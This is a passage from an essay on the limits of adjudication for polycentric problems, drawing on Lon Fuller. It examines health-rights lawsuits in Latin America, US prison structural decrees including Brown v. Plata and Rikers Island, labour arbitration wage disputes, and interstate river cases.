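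The judges could answer whether his illness was an emergency and whether he met the guidelines. They declined to decide whether he should take another patient's place on a machine. Every other patient in the unit would have had as strong an interest in the hearing as he did.

### Hundreds of thousands of lawsuits

Brazilian courts took a different approach. The 1988 constitution calls health a right of all and a duty of the state, and many judges concluded that a patient with a doctor's prescription was entitled to the drug. They then had to decide only whether the patient needed the medicine and whether the state had failed to supply it, and patients usually won.

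In Colombia anyone can ask a judge to protect a fundamental right by filing a *tutela*, an informal petition that the judge must decide within ten days. The national ombudsman counted about 143,000 health care petitions in 2008 and about 265,000 in 2024. Brazil's National Council of Justice recorded more than 600,000 new health cases in 2024, though many were against private insurers rather than the public service.

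Brazil's federal audit court found that the health ministry's spending on court-ordered medicines and supplies rose from about 70 million reais in 2008 to about 1 billion in 2015. States and cities paid for other orders. Few studies have been able to trace what patients elsewhere lost when the courts redirected this money.

Rulings that look affordable separately can be unaffordable together. Suppose a health service has a budget of 1 billion reais, and a patient asks for a drug that costs 100,000. The judge can truthfully say that this is only 0.01% of the budget. After 10,000 such rulings, nothing is left for vaccines, nurses or other patients. The court that gave out the paintings one at a time made a similar mistake, but here thousands of judges make the rulings and none of them sees the total.

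Critics in Brazil also argue that the suits favour people who already have advantages. Ana Luiza Chieffi and Rita Barata (2009) examined 2,927 suits that residents of the city of São Paulo brought against the state government in 2006. Private lawyers handled 74 per cent of them, and 47 per cent of the patients had prescriptions from private doctors. About 73 per cent lived in districts in the three least vulnerable groups on an official index. This suggests a bias towards the better off, but the index describes neighbourhoods, so it doesn't identify poor plaintiffs who live in better-off districts.

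João Biehl, Mariana Socal and Joseph Amon (2016) reached a very different conclusion from 1,262 suits for medicines in the southern state of Rio Grande do Sul. Most of the plaintiffs were poor, and public defenders represented many of them for free. More than half of the medicines they asked for were already on official lists, so public clinics should have had them in stock. Both studies can be right, though neither result holds for Brazil as a whole. Poor patients can sue in large numbers where public defenders take these cases, and patients who can afford lawyers will predominate elsewhere.

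Researchers have done less to establish whether the treatments deserved priority. Ole Norheim and Bruce Wilson (2014) studied Costa Rica, where people can petition the constitutional chamber of the supreme court without a lawyer or a fee. They ranked the medicines granted in 37 successful suits from 2008 by the severity of the disease, the benefit to the patient, cost-effectiveness and the quality of the evidence. Fewer than 3 per cent of the cases fell into the highest priority group, and about 70 per cent concerned treatments that were low priority or experimental.

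The sample is small and comes from one year. A health service that already provides most high-priority drugs will also attract few suits for them, so the result is weak evidence about the service as a whole. It is more useful for assessing what the judges added, because most of these orders required the service to buy treatments that a careful planner would have given low priority.

Defenders of the suits have a strong example from the same court. In 1997, ruling on individual petitions, it ordered the public health service to provide antiretroviral drugs to patients with AIDS. The service had refused for years because of the price. The ruling corrected a bad policy, because the service extended the treatment to patients who had never sued, and deaths fell sharply. Defenders also argue that without the courts, a patient may have nowhere to go if officials leave a list out of date for years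 or a clinic never stocks a drug that the law promises.

Separating two kinds of claim removes much of this disagreement. When a Brazilian patient asks for a medicine on the official list that her clinic has failed to supply, somebody has already decided that the service should provide it. She has a claim of entitlement, like the employee's claim to his vacation, and a judge can check it. The Colombian ombudsman has reported that a large share of the petitions there also concern services the official plan already covers. In these cases the courts are correcting poor administration, so the large number of suits is evidence of failures by clinics and insurers rather than by judges.

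A patient who claims a drug outside the list is asking the judge to change the priorities, and the critics have the better argument about these claims. The AIDS ruling shows that judges sometimes choose well, but nothing in a hearing between one patient and the state ensures that they will. In 2014 the Costa Rican court began consulting independent medical experts, who can tell a judge whether a drug works. Their advice should reduce orders for useless treatments, but it does not settle whether to fund a drug that works a little and costs as much as treating a hundred other people.

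In September 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court held that judges should generally not order drugs outside the public lists, and set conditions for exceptions. The patient must show strong scientific evidence that the drug works, that no listed drug could replace it, that he cannot afford it, and that the official decision not to list it was unlawful or a decision is overdue. These conditions give both sides more definite issues to argue about. Judges can still grant exceptions one at a time, so the total cost will depend on how strictly they apply the conditions.

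### One lawsuit over donor lungs

The interaction is especially clear with donor organs, because a pair of lungs given to one patient cannot go to another. In 2017, American rules required lungs to be offered first to patients in the donor's district, one of 58 in the country. A patient just outside the district had to wait until the hospitals inside it had declined the lungs, even if she was much closer to death than any patient there.

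On 19 November 2017 Miriam Holman, a 21-year-old patient in a New York hospital, sued the federal health department. Her lawyers challenged the district boundaries used to allocate lungs, which had little to do with medical need. They did not ask the judge to decide that she deserved a particular pair of lungs. The department told the organisation that runs the transplant network to review the rule. On 24 November the network replaced the districts with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor's hospital, so the judge never had to decide whether the old rule was lawful.

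The case shows that one patient's lawsuit can quickly lead to a new rule for everyone, if the people who run the allocation make the change. They could apply the new rule to all donors at once, while a judge who moved Holman up the list would have moved someone else down. But they acted in less than a week, without the public consultation that normally precedes such changes. Surgeons in St Louis reported in 2019 that the lungs their hospital transplanted now came from farther away and cost more to obtain.

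In March 2023 the network replaced the circle with a single score that combines urgency, expected survival, distance and several other factors, so that no boundary excludes a patient. The rules for livers were harder to change. Patients in New York, California and Massachusetts sued in 2018 for wider sharing, and the network agreed to it. Transplant hospitals in the South and Midwest, which expected to lose livers under the new rule, sued in 2019 to stop it. The rule did not finally take effect until February 2020.

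## When a court becomes a manager

When a judge orders a clinic to supply a drug, the case ends once the patient has it. But when an institution mistreats many people, a judge may order it to change how it works. Such an order, called a structural decree, reorganises the institution over time, usually under the court's continuing supervision. American federal judges issued structural decrees for segregated school systems after *Brown v. Board of Education*, and from about 1970 for prisons and mental hospitals. People brought these lawsuits to claim a right, and in many of them the judge ended up deciding how to use staff, money and space.

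### From a violation to a receiver

The first question in a prison case, whether staff violated a prisoner's rights, usually suits a hearing. In *Estelle v. Gamble* (1976), the Supreme Court held that prison staff violate the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment if they are deliberately indifferent to a prisoner's serious medical needs. A prisoner can try to prove that he had chest pains for eight hours, that the guards knew, and that no doctor came. The state can dispute each point, and the judge can rule without deciding anything about other prisoners.

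If hundreds of prisoners can prove the same violation, the judge could order the prison to obey the law, but the staff would not know from that order what to do differently. Judges have therefore tended to go through the steps below, though some cases skip or repeat a step, and many defendants settle before the judge makes any finding.

| Step | What the judge does | What the parties argue about |
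|---|---|---|
| Finding | Decides whether the institution broke the law | What happened, and whether the law forbids it |
| Plan | Orders the institution to propose changes | Whether the changes would end the violation |
| Monitor or special master | Appoints an outsider to inspect, report and sometimes draft plans | Whether the outsider's reports are right |
| Targets | Sets numbers for staff, space or waiting times | How much of each is enough |
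| Contempt | Decides whether the institution disobeyed | Whether it met the targets or had an excuse |
| Receiver | Gives an outsider some or all of the officials' powers | Whether anything milder would work |

The parties first argue about what the prison owes its prisoners. The question changes when the judge has to settle what goes into the plan. The Constitution entitles a sick prisoner to adequate care, but not to a nurse on every landing rather than a faster van to the hospital. Many combinations of nurses, vans and clinics would be adequate, and the number of nurses the prison needs depends on how many vans it has.

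*Wyatt v. Stickney* (1972) is an early example of how detailed the targets can be. Judge Frank Johnson had held that patients confined in Alabama's mental hospitals for treatment had a right to receive it. He then ordered the hospitals to provide one toilet for every eight patients, keep the temperature between 68 and 83 degrees Fahrenheit, and employ set numbers of staff in each occupation for every 250 patients. The parties had agreed on most of these standards, but the standards did not follow from the right to treatment.

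At the contempt stage, the court again faces a yes-or-no question, which is whether the hospital has complied with the decree. If the decree requires one toilet for every eight patients, a lawyer can check compliance by counting the toilets. The court can judge compliance because it set the standard itself, although a hospital could meet every target and still treat its patients badly.

### Two decrees and one prison staff

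The Supreme Court's *Brown v. Plata* (2011) describes how two lawsuits over California's prisons went through these steps. Prisoners with serious mental illnesses sued in 1990. After a 39-day trial, the judge found in 1995 that the state was systematically failing to treat them, and he appointed a special master to oversee a plan. Prisoners with other medical conditions sued in 2001. The state admitted that their care was unconstitutional and agreed to an order to improve it, but did not comply. In 2005 another judge found that a prisoner died needlessly every six to seven days, and he appointed a receiver to run prison medical care.

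Overcrowding hindered both the receiver and the special master. California had built its prisons for just under 80,000 people and was holding about 156,000. More than half of the psychiatrist posts were vacant, and the prisons had too little room for extra staff even if they could hire them. Bunks had filled space meant for treatment programmes. The receiver reported that prison managers decided every day which of the two court orders to break, because they lacked the staff to obey both.

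Suppose a prison can spare 40 officers to take patients to appointments. The medical order requires 25 officers and the mental health order requires 22. Each judge could correctly find that the prison has enough officers for his own order, but together the orders require 47. Like the Brazilian judges who ordered medicines, neither would see the total by looking only at his own case.

The prisoners' lawyers therefore asked for a limit on the prison population. Under the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996, only a three-judge court can impose one, and only after a milder order has failed. The judges must find clear and convincing evidence that crowding is the primary cause of the violation and that nothing else will remedy it. The two judges already in charge of the cases and a third heard 14 days of testimony, then gave California two years to reduce its prison population to 137.5 per cent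 of the number its prisons were designed to hold.

That meant a population of about 110,000, or up to 46,000 fewer prisoners. Expert witnesses had supported a limit of 130 per cent, while a state panel had concluded that the prisons could operate at no more than 145 per cent. The judges chose the midpoint. Each percentage point represented about 800 prisoners, so the two figures differed by about 12,000 prisoners.

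In May 2011 the Supreme Court upheld the order, five to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that no scientific tool could determine the exact reduction needed, and that the state had not tried to show that any other number would work. The question resembled a claim for damages in form, since the prisoners argued for a lower number and the state could have argued for a higher one. The judges let the state choose how to reach the limit. It could build prisons, move prisoners elsewhere, give credits for good conduct, or stop sending people back to prison for minor parole violations.

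The limit therefore required less day-to-day management from the judges than running the medical service did. But Kennedy also wrote that a court that orders changes throughout an institution must keep assessing the effects and may have to amend its order. A manager also works this way, whereas a judge who awards damages does not normally check every year whether the sum was right.

### The objection that judges were managing

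Justice Antonin Scalia, in a dissent that Justice Clarence Thomas joined, called the order "perhaps the most radical injunction issued by a court in our Nation's history". He argued that courts had traditionally ordered single acts, such as handing over a document, and that structural decrees turn judges into long-term administrators. Fuller had described a similar conflict among labour arbitrators. Some saw themselves as judges, while others treated the dispute before them as a chance to put the whole workplace in order. He called the second group "labor-relations physicians" and reported their critics' charge that they had a judge's powers without accepting the restraints.

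Scalia also denied that a prison system as a whole can violate the Constitution. In his view, only prisoners who have been denied care have a claim, and most of those who would benefit from early release were healthy. This is his weakest argument as an objection to adjudication, because both sides can present evidence about a risk that many people share, even if nobody can tell which of them will be harmed. Scalia accepted that a court could issue an order for an entire prison whose cells were dangerously cold. The risk of untreated illness is harder to measure than temperature, but litigants can still prove it.

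Scalia's objection to the evidence is better. The judges had found that California could release prisoners early without endangering the public. He called this a policy prediction in the form of a finding of fact, and thought judges with different views on punishment would have found the opposite. He added that they had relied on reports from the receiver and the special master, whom the state could not cross-examine. Fuller had objected to private consultations for the same reason.

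In addition to the reports, the court had testimony from California's own prison officials that crowding prevented adequate care. The governor had also declared an emergency in 2006 because of the crowding. The finding that crowding caused the inadequate care was therefore well supported, but the prediction about crime was much less certain.

Scalia also complained that the judges had heard the figures 130 and 145 and "decided to split the difference". Juries may do much the same with damages, but one party normally pays those to the other. A population limit also affects crime victims and the counties that have to supervise the people released. The 1996 Act partly addresses this by letting legislators, prosecutors and other officials join the case to oppose a limit, but future victims still have to rely on those officials to speak for them.

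### Rikers Island, from settlement to outside control

Rikers Island, New York City's main jail complex, went through the steps more slowly. Most of the people there are awaiting trial. In 2011 a group of prisoners sued over beatings by guards, and the city settled in July 2015. WBUR's *The federal takeover of Rikers Island* (2025) lists the terms, which included a federal monitor, new rules on the use of force and 7,800 more cameras.

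The settlement became an order that Judge Laura Taylor Swain could enforce. She has twice held the city in contempt. The second time, in November 2024, she found that it had violated 18 provisions, according to Law360's *Judge Taps Ex-CIA, Corrections Pro To Clean Up NYC's Rikers*. She declined to appoint a receiver with sweeping powers, but rejected the city's proposal to give its own jails commissioner more authority. In May 2025 she decided to appoint a "remediation manager" who would report to her and could take all necessary action to end the violations. In January 2026 she chose Nicholas Deml, a former head of Vermont's prisons. New England Public Media's *Former Vermont corrections commissioner appointed to oversee Rikers Island jail* (2026) reports that he and the city had 21 days to submit a plan for working together, including a budget and staff for his team.

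Deml did not replace the commissioner, Stanley Richards, who took office a few weeks later, or the monitor, Steve Martin. Kost reported in *NYC jail reform seemed on track* (2026) that legal experts considered it almost unprecedented to have both a monitor and an outside manager. On 1 September Richards' chief of staff told senior staff to brief the commissioner before sharing any ideas or work with Martin, Deml or City Hall. Martin learned of this from an anonymous tip and complained to the judge. She reminded the department that the monitor had a right to speak to any employee in confidence, and that it had to consult him three weeks before introducing a new policy. Richards promised to address Martin's concerns.

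Martin's team used Fuller's word in the Nunez Independent Monitor's *Status Report* (2026), filed on 30 September, writing that "polycentric issues" kept the jails from working. Officers left their posts for long periods, often without anyone noticing, and cell doors stayed unsecured. The department could not reliably say where all its staff were assigned. The monitors wanted it to stop pursuing so many reforms at once and concentrate on four basic matters, including leadership, staff deployment and security.

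These problems are hard to argue about one at a time. If the judge orders officers to check every cell more often, the department needs enough officers on each unit. It cannot tell where it is short until it knows how many posts it has and who fills them, and moving officers to one unit may leave another unguarded. By November a consultant working for Deml had produced what Martin called the first reliable count of staff posts in more than a decade. Neither side had that count before, so a hearing could not have obtained it from them.

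Other problems at Rikers are much simpler. Kost (2026), in *Rikers detainees were routinely strip-searched in violation of policy, monitor finds*, describes a July 2023 security memo directing officers to search detainees in one unit whenever they moved between their cells and the dayroom. The department's policy required searches only when detainees entered or left the unit. Martin discovered the memo in October 2026, and the department agreed to withdraw it. A detainee who objects to such a search makes a claim of entitlement, and a judge can settle it by reading the policy and finding out what the officers did.

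The decree had not made the jails safe by late 2026. In a November report of more than 400 pages, Martin again called progress "glacial", although he said that the new leaders cooperated better. According to Kost, at least nine people had died in the department's custody that year. AP's *New York's new jails boss once served time in a cell block* (2026) gives 15 deaths for 2025. These numbers are too small to show that Deml's appointment made a difference, and the 2026 figure does not cover the full year. On 3 December, Lau (2026) reported in *An 'ongoing risk of harm' on Rikers Island persists, says federal monitor* that the monitor had warned of continuing danger.

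The city is also trying to close the complex, which a 2019 law requires it to do by 2027. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has called that deadline practically impossible. NPR's *New York City unveils a bold plan to move its jails* (2026) reported that his administration unveiled a new plan on 20 November. The judge's orders do not determine whether or when Rikers closes, so the commissioner has to prepare the move to new jails while repairing the current ones.

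### What kind of lawsuit this is

In *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (1976), the Harvard law professor Abram Chayes argued that American courts had developed a new model of litigation. In his account, a traditional lawsuit involves two parties and a past event. The remedy follows from the wrong, so a defendant who has caused $10,000 of damage pays $10,000, and then the case ends. In the new kind of lawsuit, the parties are numerous and may change, the judge helps design a remedy for the future, and the case continues while people carry out that remedy.

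Chayes thought judges had some advantages in this work because they are less exposed to political pressure than elected officials and can get information from opposing lawyers that would be lost on its way up a bureaucracy. The dispute over access to jail staff in New York supports his point about information. His account also helps show where the question before the judge changes. The judge may know from the violation what the remedy must achieve but not how to achieve it.

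Owen Fiss of Yale Law School argued in *The Forms of Justice* (1979) that the purpose of adjudication is to give meaning to public values such as equality and humane treatment, and that settling disputes is only one of its uses. He thought Fuller had mistaken a quarrel between two individuals for the whole of adjudication. In a structural case, the wrong is a condition within an organisation, and the victims are a group. Fiss thought somebody must represent the group's interests, but that its members need not all take part. He also saw a danger that judges might come to identify with an institution after years of rebuilding it.

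Fiss gives a good reason for a court to hear the prisoners' complaint. His argument is less helpful when the judge must choose between nurses and vans, because the right to humane treatment requires a working medical service but doesn't determine which to choose. The judge can still say that the right would be worthless if nobody made the choice. That may justify making it, but it gives the parties no better standard to argue from.

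Robert Bone argued in a 1995 article, *Lon Fuller's Theory of Adjudication and the False Dichotomy Between Dispute Resolution and Public Law Models of Litigation*, that critics had misread Fuller as a defender of private dispute resolution. On Bone's reading, Fuller also gave courts the public task of working out a society's shared principles and explaining decisions by them. Fuller's own examples support Bone, since he thought the paintings and the wage scale, both private matters, were unfit for adjudication. The limit Fuller proposed therefore does not follow Fiss's distinction between private quarrels and public values.

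Donald Horowitz was more concerned with whether judges could do the work well. In *The Courts and Social Policy* (1977), he examined cases including *Hobson v. Hansen*, in which a judge ordered the public schools in Washington, D.C., to keep each elementary school's per-pupil spending on teachers within 5 per cent of the average. Officials complied largely by moving teachers between schools, including specialists in subjects such as music. The judge could check the spending figures, but they did not measure what the plaintiffs wanted, and Horowitz found little reason to think that poorer children were better taught as a result of the order.

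Horowitz also thought that the cases people bring to court are often unrepresentative, so judges may make rules for thousands of institutions after seeing the worst one. Cavanagh and Sarat (1980), in *Thinking About Courts*, answered that critics had likewise built theories of judicial failure on a handful of bad cases. They argued that courts adapt their procedures, and that anyone who calls courts incompetent has to show that a legislature or an agency would do better. They reported that about 200 school districts, with more than five million pupils, were following court-ordered desegregation plans. This is evidence that people accepted the courts' authority, but it does not show how well the plans worked.

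Cavanagh and Sarat found Fuller's definition of adjudication abstract and somewhat arbitrary. They preferred to start from what the Constitution requires of American courts: an impartial judge, a meaningful chance to be heard, and decisions that apply legal rules to facts. These requirements are very close to Fuller's, so a judge who designs a staffing plan may strain both.

Fuller never denied that courts can do work other than adjudication, such as receiverships. In 1894 court-appointed receivers were running more than a fifth of the railway mileage in the United States. A railway receiver had much of the authority that a manager needs, since he could hire crews, change timetables and sell property. He also had a common aim to pursue, because the creditors shared an interest in keeping the trains earning money.

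Courts that become managers often lack authority over some of the things that interact with what they manage. California's medical receiver had no power over how many people judges and parole officers sent to prison. The population limit in *Plata* was an attempt to control the size of the prison population. At Rikers, Deml shares authority with a commissioner who answers to the mayor.

Some later scholars have given the judge a smaller role. Schlanger (1999), in *Beyond the Hero Judge*, stresses that lawyers and officials on both sides also shape these cases. In *Destabilization Rights* (2004), Charles Sabel and William Simon describe a shift from detailed commands to decrees that set goals, measure results and let the institution revise its methods. This approach leaves most of the management to the institution's own managers, but it depends on the institution being able to learn from its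 results, which a jail department that does not know where its officers are would struggle to do.

### Whether conditions improved

The best general evidence on prisons is fairly favourable to the courts. Richard Boylan and Naci Mocan (2014) compared American states before and after courts intervened over prison crowding. They found that the interventions reduced deaths among prisoners and raised spending per prisoner. States also spent less on cash welfare, which suggests that poor people outside prison bore part of the cost. No judge had ordered that cut, and welfare recipients were not parties to the lawsuits.

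Conditions can also get worse before they improve. Texas had long used selected prisoners, known as building tenders, to keep order among the rest. After a federal judge condemned conditions in the state's prisons in 1980, the state agreed to end the practice, but it lacked enough trained guards to replace the tenders. Prisoners killed 52 other prisoners in 1984 and 1985. The killings fell sharply after the state hired more guards and isolated gang members. The tenders had been brutal, and the judge was right to object to them, but removing them safely depended on how quickly the state could replace them.

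Steven Levitt (1996) estimated that each one-prisoner reduction caused by prison overcrowding lawsuits led to about 15 more crimes a year, which supports Scalia's fear about early release. But when California later moved many lower-level offenders to county supervision or county jails, starting in October 2011, Magnus Lofstrom and Steven Raphael (2016) found no clear effect on violent crime, though car thefts increased. One likely reason is that California had been imprisoning so many people that those it now kept out of prison were less dangerous than the prisoners in Levitt's data.

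ESCR-Net's *Brown v. Plata* notes that the three-judge court gave California two more years to comply. The state got below the limit in early 2015, but some of the difficulty had moved to county jails, which now held people for longer. Prisoners sued several counties over health care in those jails.

Medical care in the state prisons improved slowly. Reviewers counted 66 preventable or possibly preventable deaths in 2006, 68 in 2007 and 66 in 2008. The number dropped to 46 in 2009, before the Supreme Court approved the population limit, so the limit cannot explain the drop. The receiver began returning medical care at individual prisons to state control in 2015. In the mental health case, a judge held the state in contempt in 2024 over unfilled posts and turned to a receiver the following year, 35 years after the prisoners sued.

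### The limits Congress set in 1996

Prison officials and state lawyers had complained for years that decrees required more than the Constitution did and outlasted the problems that justified them. Apart from its rules on population limits, the Prison Litigation Reform Act requires every order about prison conditions to be narrowly drawn, go no further than necessary, and use the least intrusive means of correcting the violation. A court can enforce a settlement as an order only if it meets the same test. Prison officials can therefore no longer agree to a generous decree and later use it to obtain money from the legislature.

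The Act also restores some ordinary judicial restraints by requiring special masters to make findings on the record and barring them from communicating privately with one side. But it does not mention receivers, and a federal appeals court held in 2003 that monitors of New York City's jails were not special masters under the Act because they had no judicial powers. A monitor can therefore take a confidential call from a jail officer, which would be improper for a judge but is very useful for finding out what happens in a jail.

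Two years after a court issues an order, officials can ask to end it. The judge must end it unless he finds that a violation is continuing and that the order is still necessary to correct it. This rule returns the parties to the original question of whether the prison is breaking the law, and it prevents a judge from keeping an order in force only because it has made the prison better run. The rule does not quickly end a case like Rikers, because the court stays involved as long as the jails remain unconstitutional.

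## When a judge becomes a negotiator

Many prison decrees began as settlements. A judge who cannot work out how many nurses a prison needs can press the two sides to agree on a number. Fuller studied how labour arbitrators are tempted to do the same. His main example was the division of a fixed wage fund among the jobs in a plant, where raising the pay for one job leaves less for the others.

Suppose the plant has 10 welders, 20 crane drivers and 70 assemblers, and the fund is 500 cents an hour. After the hearing, the arbitrator drafts a scale and shows it to each side privately. The company tells him that rival firms are hiring away its crane drivers and that it could keep its welders for less. The union's officers tell him that the assemblers, who have most of the votes, will reject anything under 3 cents, and that the welders would grumble but accept 7.

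| Proposal | Each welder | Each crane driver | Each assembler | Total for the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 20 cents | 8 cents | 2 cents | 500 cents |
| After the company's comments | 14 cents | 11 cents | 2 cents | 500 cents |
| After the union's comments | 7 cents | 11 cents | 3 cents | 500 cents |

Neither side would have told him this at an open hearing, because the company would have given the crane drivers an argument for their next pay claim, and the officers would have admitted that they were ready to sacrifice the welders. Fuller calls mediation the obvious way to handle such a case, and thinks its dangers are smallest here because everyone can see the need for it.

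### What a mediator learns

The dangers are greater when somebody has a claim of entitlement. Fuller imagines an arbitrator who has heard a dismissed employee's case and is almost certain to reinstate him. The arbitrator tries for a settlement first, and learns in private that some respected people in the union want the dismissal to stand. They concede that the employee is probably innocent but consider him an ambitious troublemaker. If the talks fail, the arbitrator has to decide whether the company had just cause, and what he has learned has no bearing on that. But he may be unable to forget it, and the employee can't answer it because he doesn't know anyone said it.

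Even an arbitrator who could forget what he learned as a mediator would have trouble convincing the parties that he had. As a mediator he had to find out what would please them, so they may suspect that his award was meant to please one of them. Fuller calls this "confusion of role". There is less room for this confusion in the wage case, because the contract did not entitle the welders to either 20 cents or 7.

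An arbitrator who wants a settlement can threaten to decide the case, which an ordinary mediator cannot do. Harry Shulman, the longtime umpire between Ford and its union, recommended in 1955 that arbitrators sometimes use the "gentle pressure of a threat of decision". He meant disputes over which group of workers may do which jobs. Fuller agrees that these disputes can be polycentric, but he thinks an agreement made under threat is no more wholesome than a plain award. He compares the arbitrator to a father who wants his children to obey and insists that they smile. A person can keep his dignity while accepting a judgment he dislikes, but he loses it if he has to pretend that he agreed.

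### Awards that the parties wrote

Sometimes the representatives of both sides settle a dispute and ask the arbitrator to issue their terms as his own award. Fuller does not condemn every such case. If an arbitrator has heard five of six closely related grievances and run out of time, and everyone can tell how he would decide the sixth, he does little harm by including an agreed answer to it in his awards. At the other extreme, witnesses testify and lawyers argue for days even though the representatives fixed the result before the hearing.

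A wage fund encourages this practice because any settlement moves money from some union members to others, and the officers who gave up the welders' 20 cents would prefer the welders to blame the arbitrator. Fuller's best objection is that the people who represent a union at an arbitration could seldom bind it to a new contract on their own, so an arbitrator who signs their agreement helps them avoid seeking the members' approval.

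Companies and unions rarely change an award afterwards, so the arbitrator has a reason to mediate before he rules. A hearing often prepares the parties to settle, because each side has usually underestimated the other's case.

An arbitrator can sometimes use that moment while still acting as a judge. In one of Fuller's examples, workers called out on a holiday claim triple pay, and the contract seems to entitle them to it. The company fears that employees will arrange for only those who qualify for triple pay to be available in emergencies, and the union has offered to agree on a safeguard. The arbitrator asks each side, in front of the other, to outline the opinion he would have to write in its favour. The company cannot outline a convincing one, so it has a good reason to accept the union's offer. Fuller reports that at least one case like this settled within two days. The method works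 because the contract settles the question and the company can predict the ruling, so it would help much less with the wage fund.

### Four ways to set the wage scale

Fuller considers four devices for polycentric cases. The arbitrator can mediate openly, as in the example above, and put the result into an award. This reveals the most about what each side can accept. But if the talks break down, he must go back to judging, and if they succeed, the award will almost certainly look as if the representatives fixed it.

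He can instead publish a tentative award and invite both sides to argue against making it final. Everybody sees the same draft and can challenge it, so this method is closest to an ordinary hearing. But a complicated scale might need many drafts, and each one raises expectations. Assemblers who have read that they will get 3 cents will resent a final award of 2, even if the change greatly improves the scale as a whole. The argument over a draft can also turn into bargaining in front of whoever is in the room.

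On a three-member board, each side appoints one member and a neutral person chairs it. The appointed members are supposed to act partly as judges and partly as advocates, which few people do well. If the award needs a majority, the chairman has to win over one of them. He may think 8 cents is right for the crane drivers but settle on 11 because the company's member will vote for it. Fuller wanted arbitrators to give up such boards in most cases.

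He preferred a single arbitrator who must discuss his proposed award with two advisers, one named in advance by each side, before making it final. The arbitrator may disregard their advice and does not have to bargain for a vote, and everyone knows whom he consulted. But the advisers meet him together, so the company's adviser may still keep quiet about the crane drivers. Two advisers may also be too few, since at least three groups of workers have competing interests in the fund. This arrangement is probably the best of the four at protecting the arbitrator's office, though it may give him less of the information that made mediation attractive.

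Shulman thought that arbitrators needed few such safeguards, because parties who dislike an arbitrator's methods can dismiss him. Fuller replied that the workers in a factory have seldom really approved those methods. In *The Uses and Misuses of Tripartite Boards in Grievance Arbitration*, Davey accepts that arbitrators like to leave the choice of procedure to the parties, but denies that the parties are necessarily right.

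Nathan Feinsinger, then the permanent umpire between General Motors and its union, replied to Fuller's paper. He observed that a final award may not end a dispute. If General Motors won a case about seniority, for example, the local union might raise the same grievance again as a dispute over production standards, which the contract did not send to arbitration. He wanted the parties to help evaluate a case "on the table, not under the table", and thought mediation was particularly important when the issues were polycentric. The two men disagreed less than this suggests, since both objected to secret dealings and Fuller confined his devices to a small portion of cases, in which he accepted that an ordinary hearing would not work.

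### Rivers that states share

Fuller called the sharing of an international river the classic polycentric problem of international law, because diversion, pollution, power generation, navigation and fishing all affect one another. American states can take their own river disputes directly to the U.S. Supreme Court. The Court appoints a special master, usually a lawyer or retired judge, who hears the evidence and recommends a decision.

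If the states have no agreement and Congress has not divided the water, the Court applies equitable apportionment. In *Nebraska v. Wyoming* (1945) Justice Douglas wrote that the older use should generally prevail in states whose own law follows that rule. But he also listed many other considerations, including climate, existing uses, the water that returns to the river after irrigation, storage, waste, and the harm to upstream users compared with the benefit downstream. He assigned no weights to them. The Court gave Nebraska 75 per cent and Wyoming 25 per cent of the summer flow on one stretch of the North Platte. Nebraska returned to the Court in 1986, and the states settled that dispute in 2001.

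The Court makes its task easier by requiring proof of injury before it divides water between states. A state that wants to restrict another state's water use must show serious harm by clear and convincing evidence. In *Florida v. Georgia* (2021), Florida blamed Georgia's farms for the collapse of its oyster fishery. The justices unanimously rejected the claim because Florida had not proved that Georgia's water use, rather than drought or Florida's own overharvesting, had caused the collapse. They could therefore decide the case without choosing how to share the river.

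The Court has long told states that they would do better to settle river disputes by agreement. In *Colorado v. Kansas* (1943), it said that these disputes involve near-sovereign governments and changing conditions, and so call for "expert administration rather than judicial imposition of a hard and fast rule". The Constitution lets states make compacts with each other if Congress consents, and a compact can set up a commission, measuring stations and formulas for dry years. A court can later interpret the compact's terms, so a state that sues under them has a claim of entitlement, whereas a state that asks for an equitable apportionment has little more than a list of considerations for the court to weigh.

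### A settlement that left out one party

The Rio Grande Compact of 1938 divides the river among Colorado, New Mexico and Texas. Texas sued in 2013, claiming that farmers in southern New Mexico were pumping groundwater connected to the river and so taking water meant for Texas. The federal government runs the dams there, has contracts to deliver the water, and owes water to Mexico under a treaty. The Supreme Court let the government join the case with its own claims under the compact.

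The three states later agreed to measure Texas's share at a gauge near El Paso, under a formula that accepted the effects of pumping between 1951 and 1978. The federal government objected that the compact allowed much less pumping. The special master recommended that the Court approve the deal anyway.

In *Texas v. New Mexico* (2024), the Supreme Court refused, five to four, to approve the states' settlement. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote for the majority that the settlement would dispose of the federal government's claims without its consent, and that settling parties cannot do this to another party. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, thought that the federal government could pursue any remaining claims in other courts and that the states had settled their dispute sensibly.

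Gorsuch had a practical point, since the special master had already spent years on the case. But a settlement can take the place of a judgment because the parties consent to it, and the majority's rule protects that consent. Texas and New Mexico could give up their own claims. If they could also give up the federal government's, the Court would be imposing a result on the government without ruling on the merits, much as an arbitrator does when he signs an award that others have fixed. KJZZ's *Arizona water agencies are in court over the Colorado River* (2026) reports that the dispute settled in early 2026, after 13 years.

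### The Colorado River after 2026

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in seven states, as well as 30 Native American tribes and part of Mexico. A 1922 compact allotted 7.5 million acre-feet a year to the four Upper Basin states (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the same amount to the three Lower Basin states (Arizona, California and Nevada). An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre a foot deep. A 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 million, bringing the total to 16.5 million. According to The Water Desk's *Fearing ‘catastrophic impacts’ from water cuts, Nevada sues feds*, the river's natural flow has averaged about 14.7 million acre-feet a year, and from 2020 to 2024 it averaged 11.2 million.

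The Supreme Court has already ruled on how part of the Colorado River is divided. In *Arizona v. California* (1963), after a special master had heard 340 witnesses, the Court interpreted a 1928 statute. It held that Congress had itself fixed the Lower Basin's shares and had left the polycentric question of how to spread a shortage to the Secretary of the Interior, as the river's manager.

The main rules for sharing shortages and running the Colorado River's two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire at the end of 2026. The Lower Basin states offered to take less water and wanted the Upper Basin states to cut back too. The upper states refused new mandatory cuts. They argued that they already use less in dry years because less snow melts, while they still have to let a fixed amount flow downstream. The states missed federal deadlines in November 2025 and February 2026. According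 to the Interior Department's *Record of Decision* (2026), the Secretary then convened all seven governors, which no Secretary had done in modern times, but the states still did not reach an agreement.

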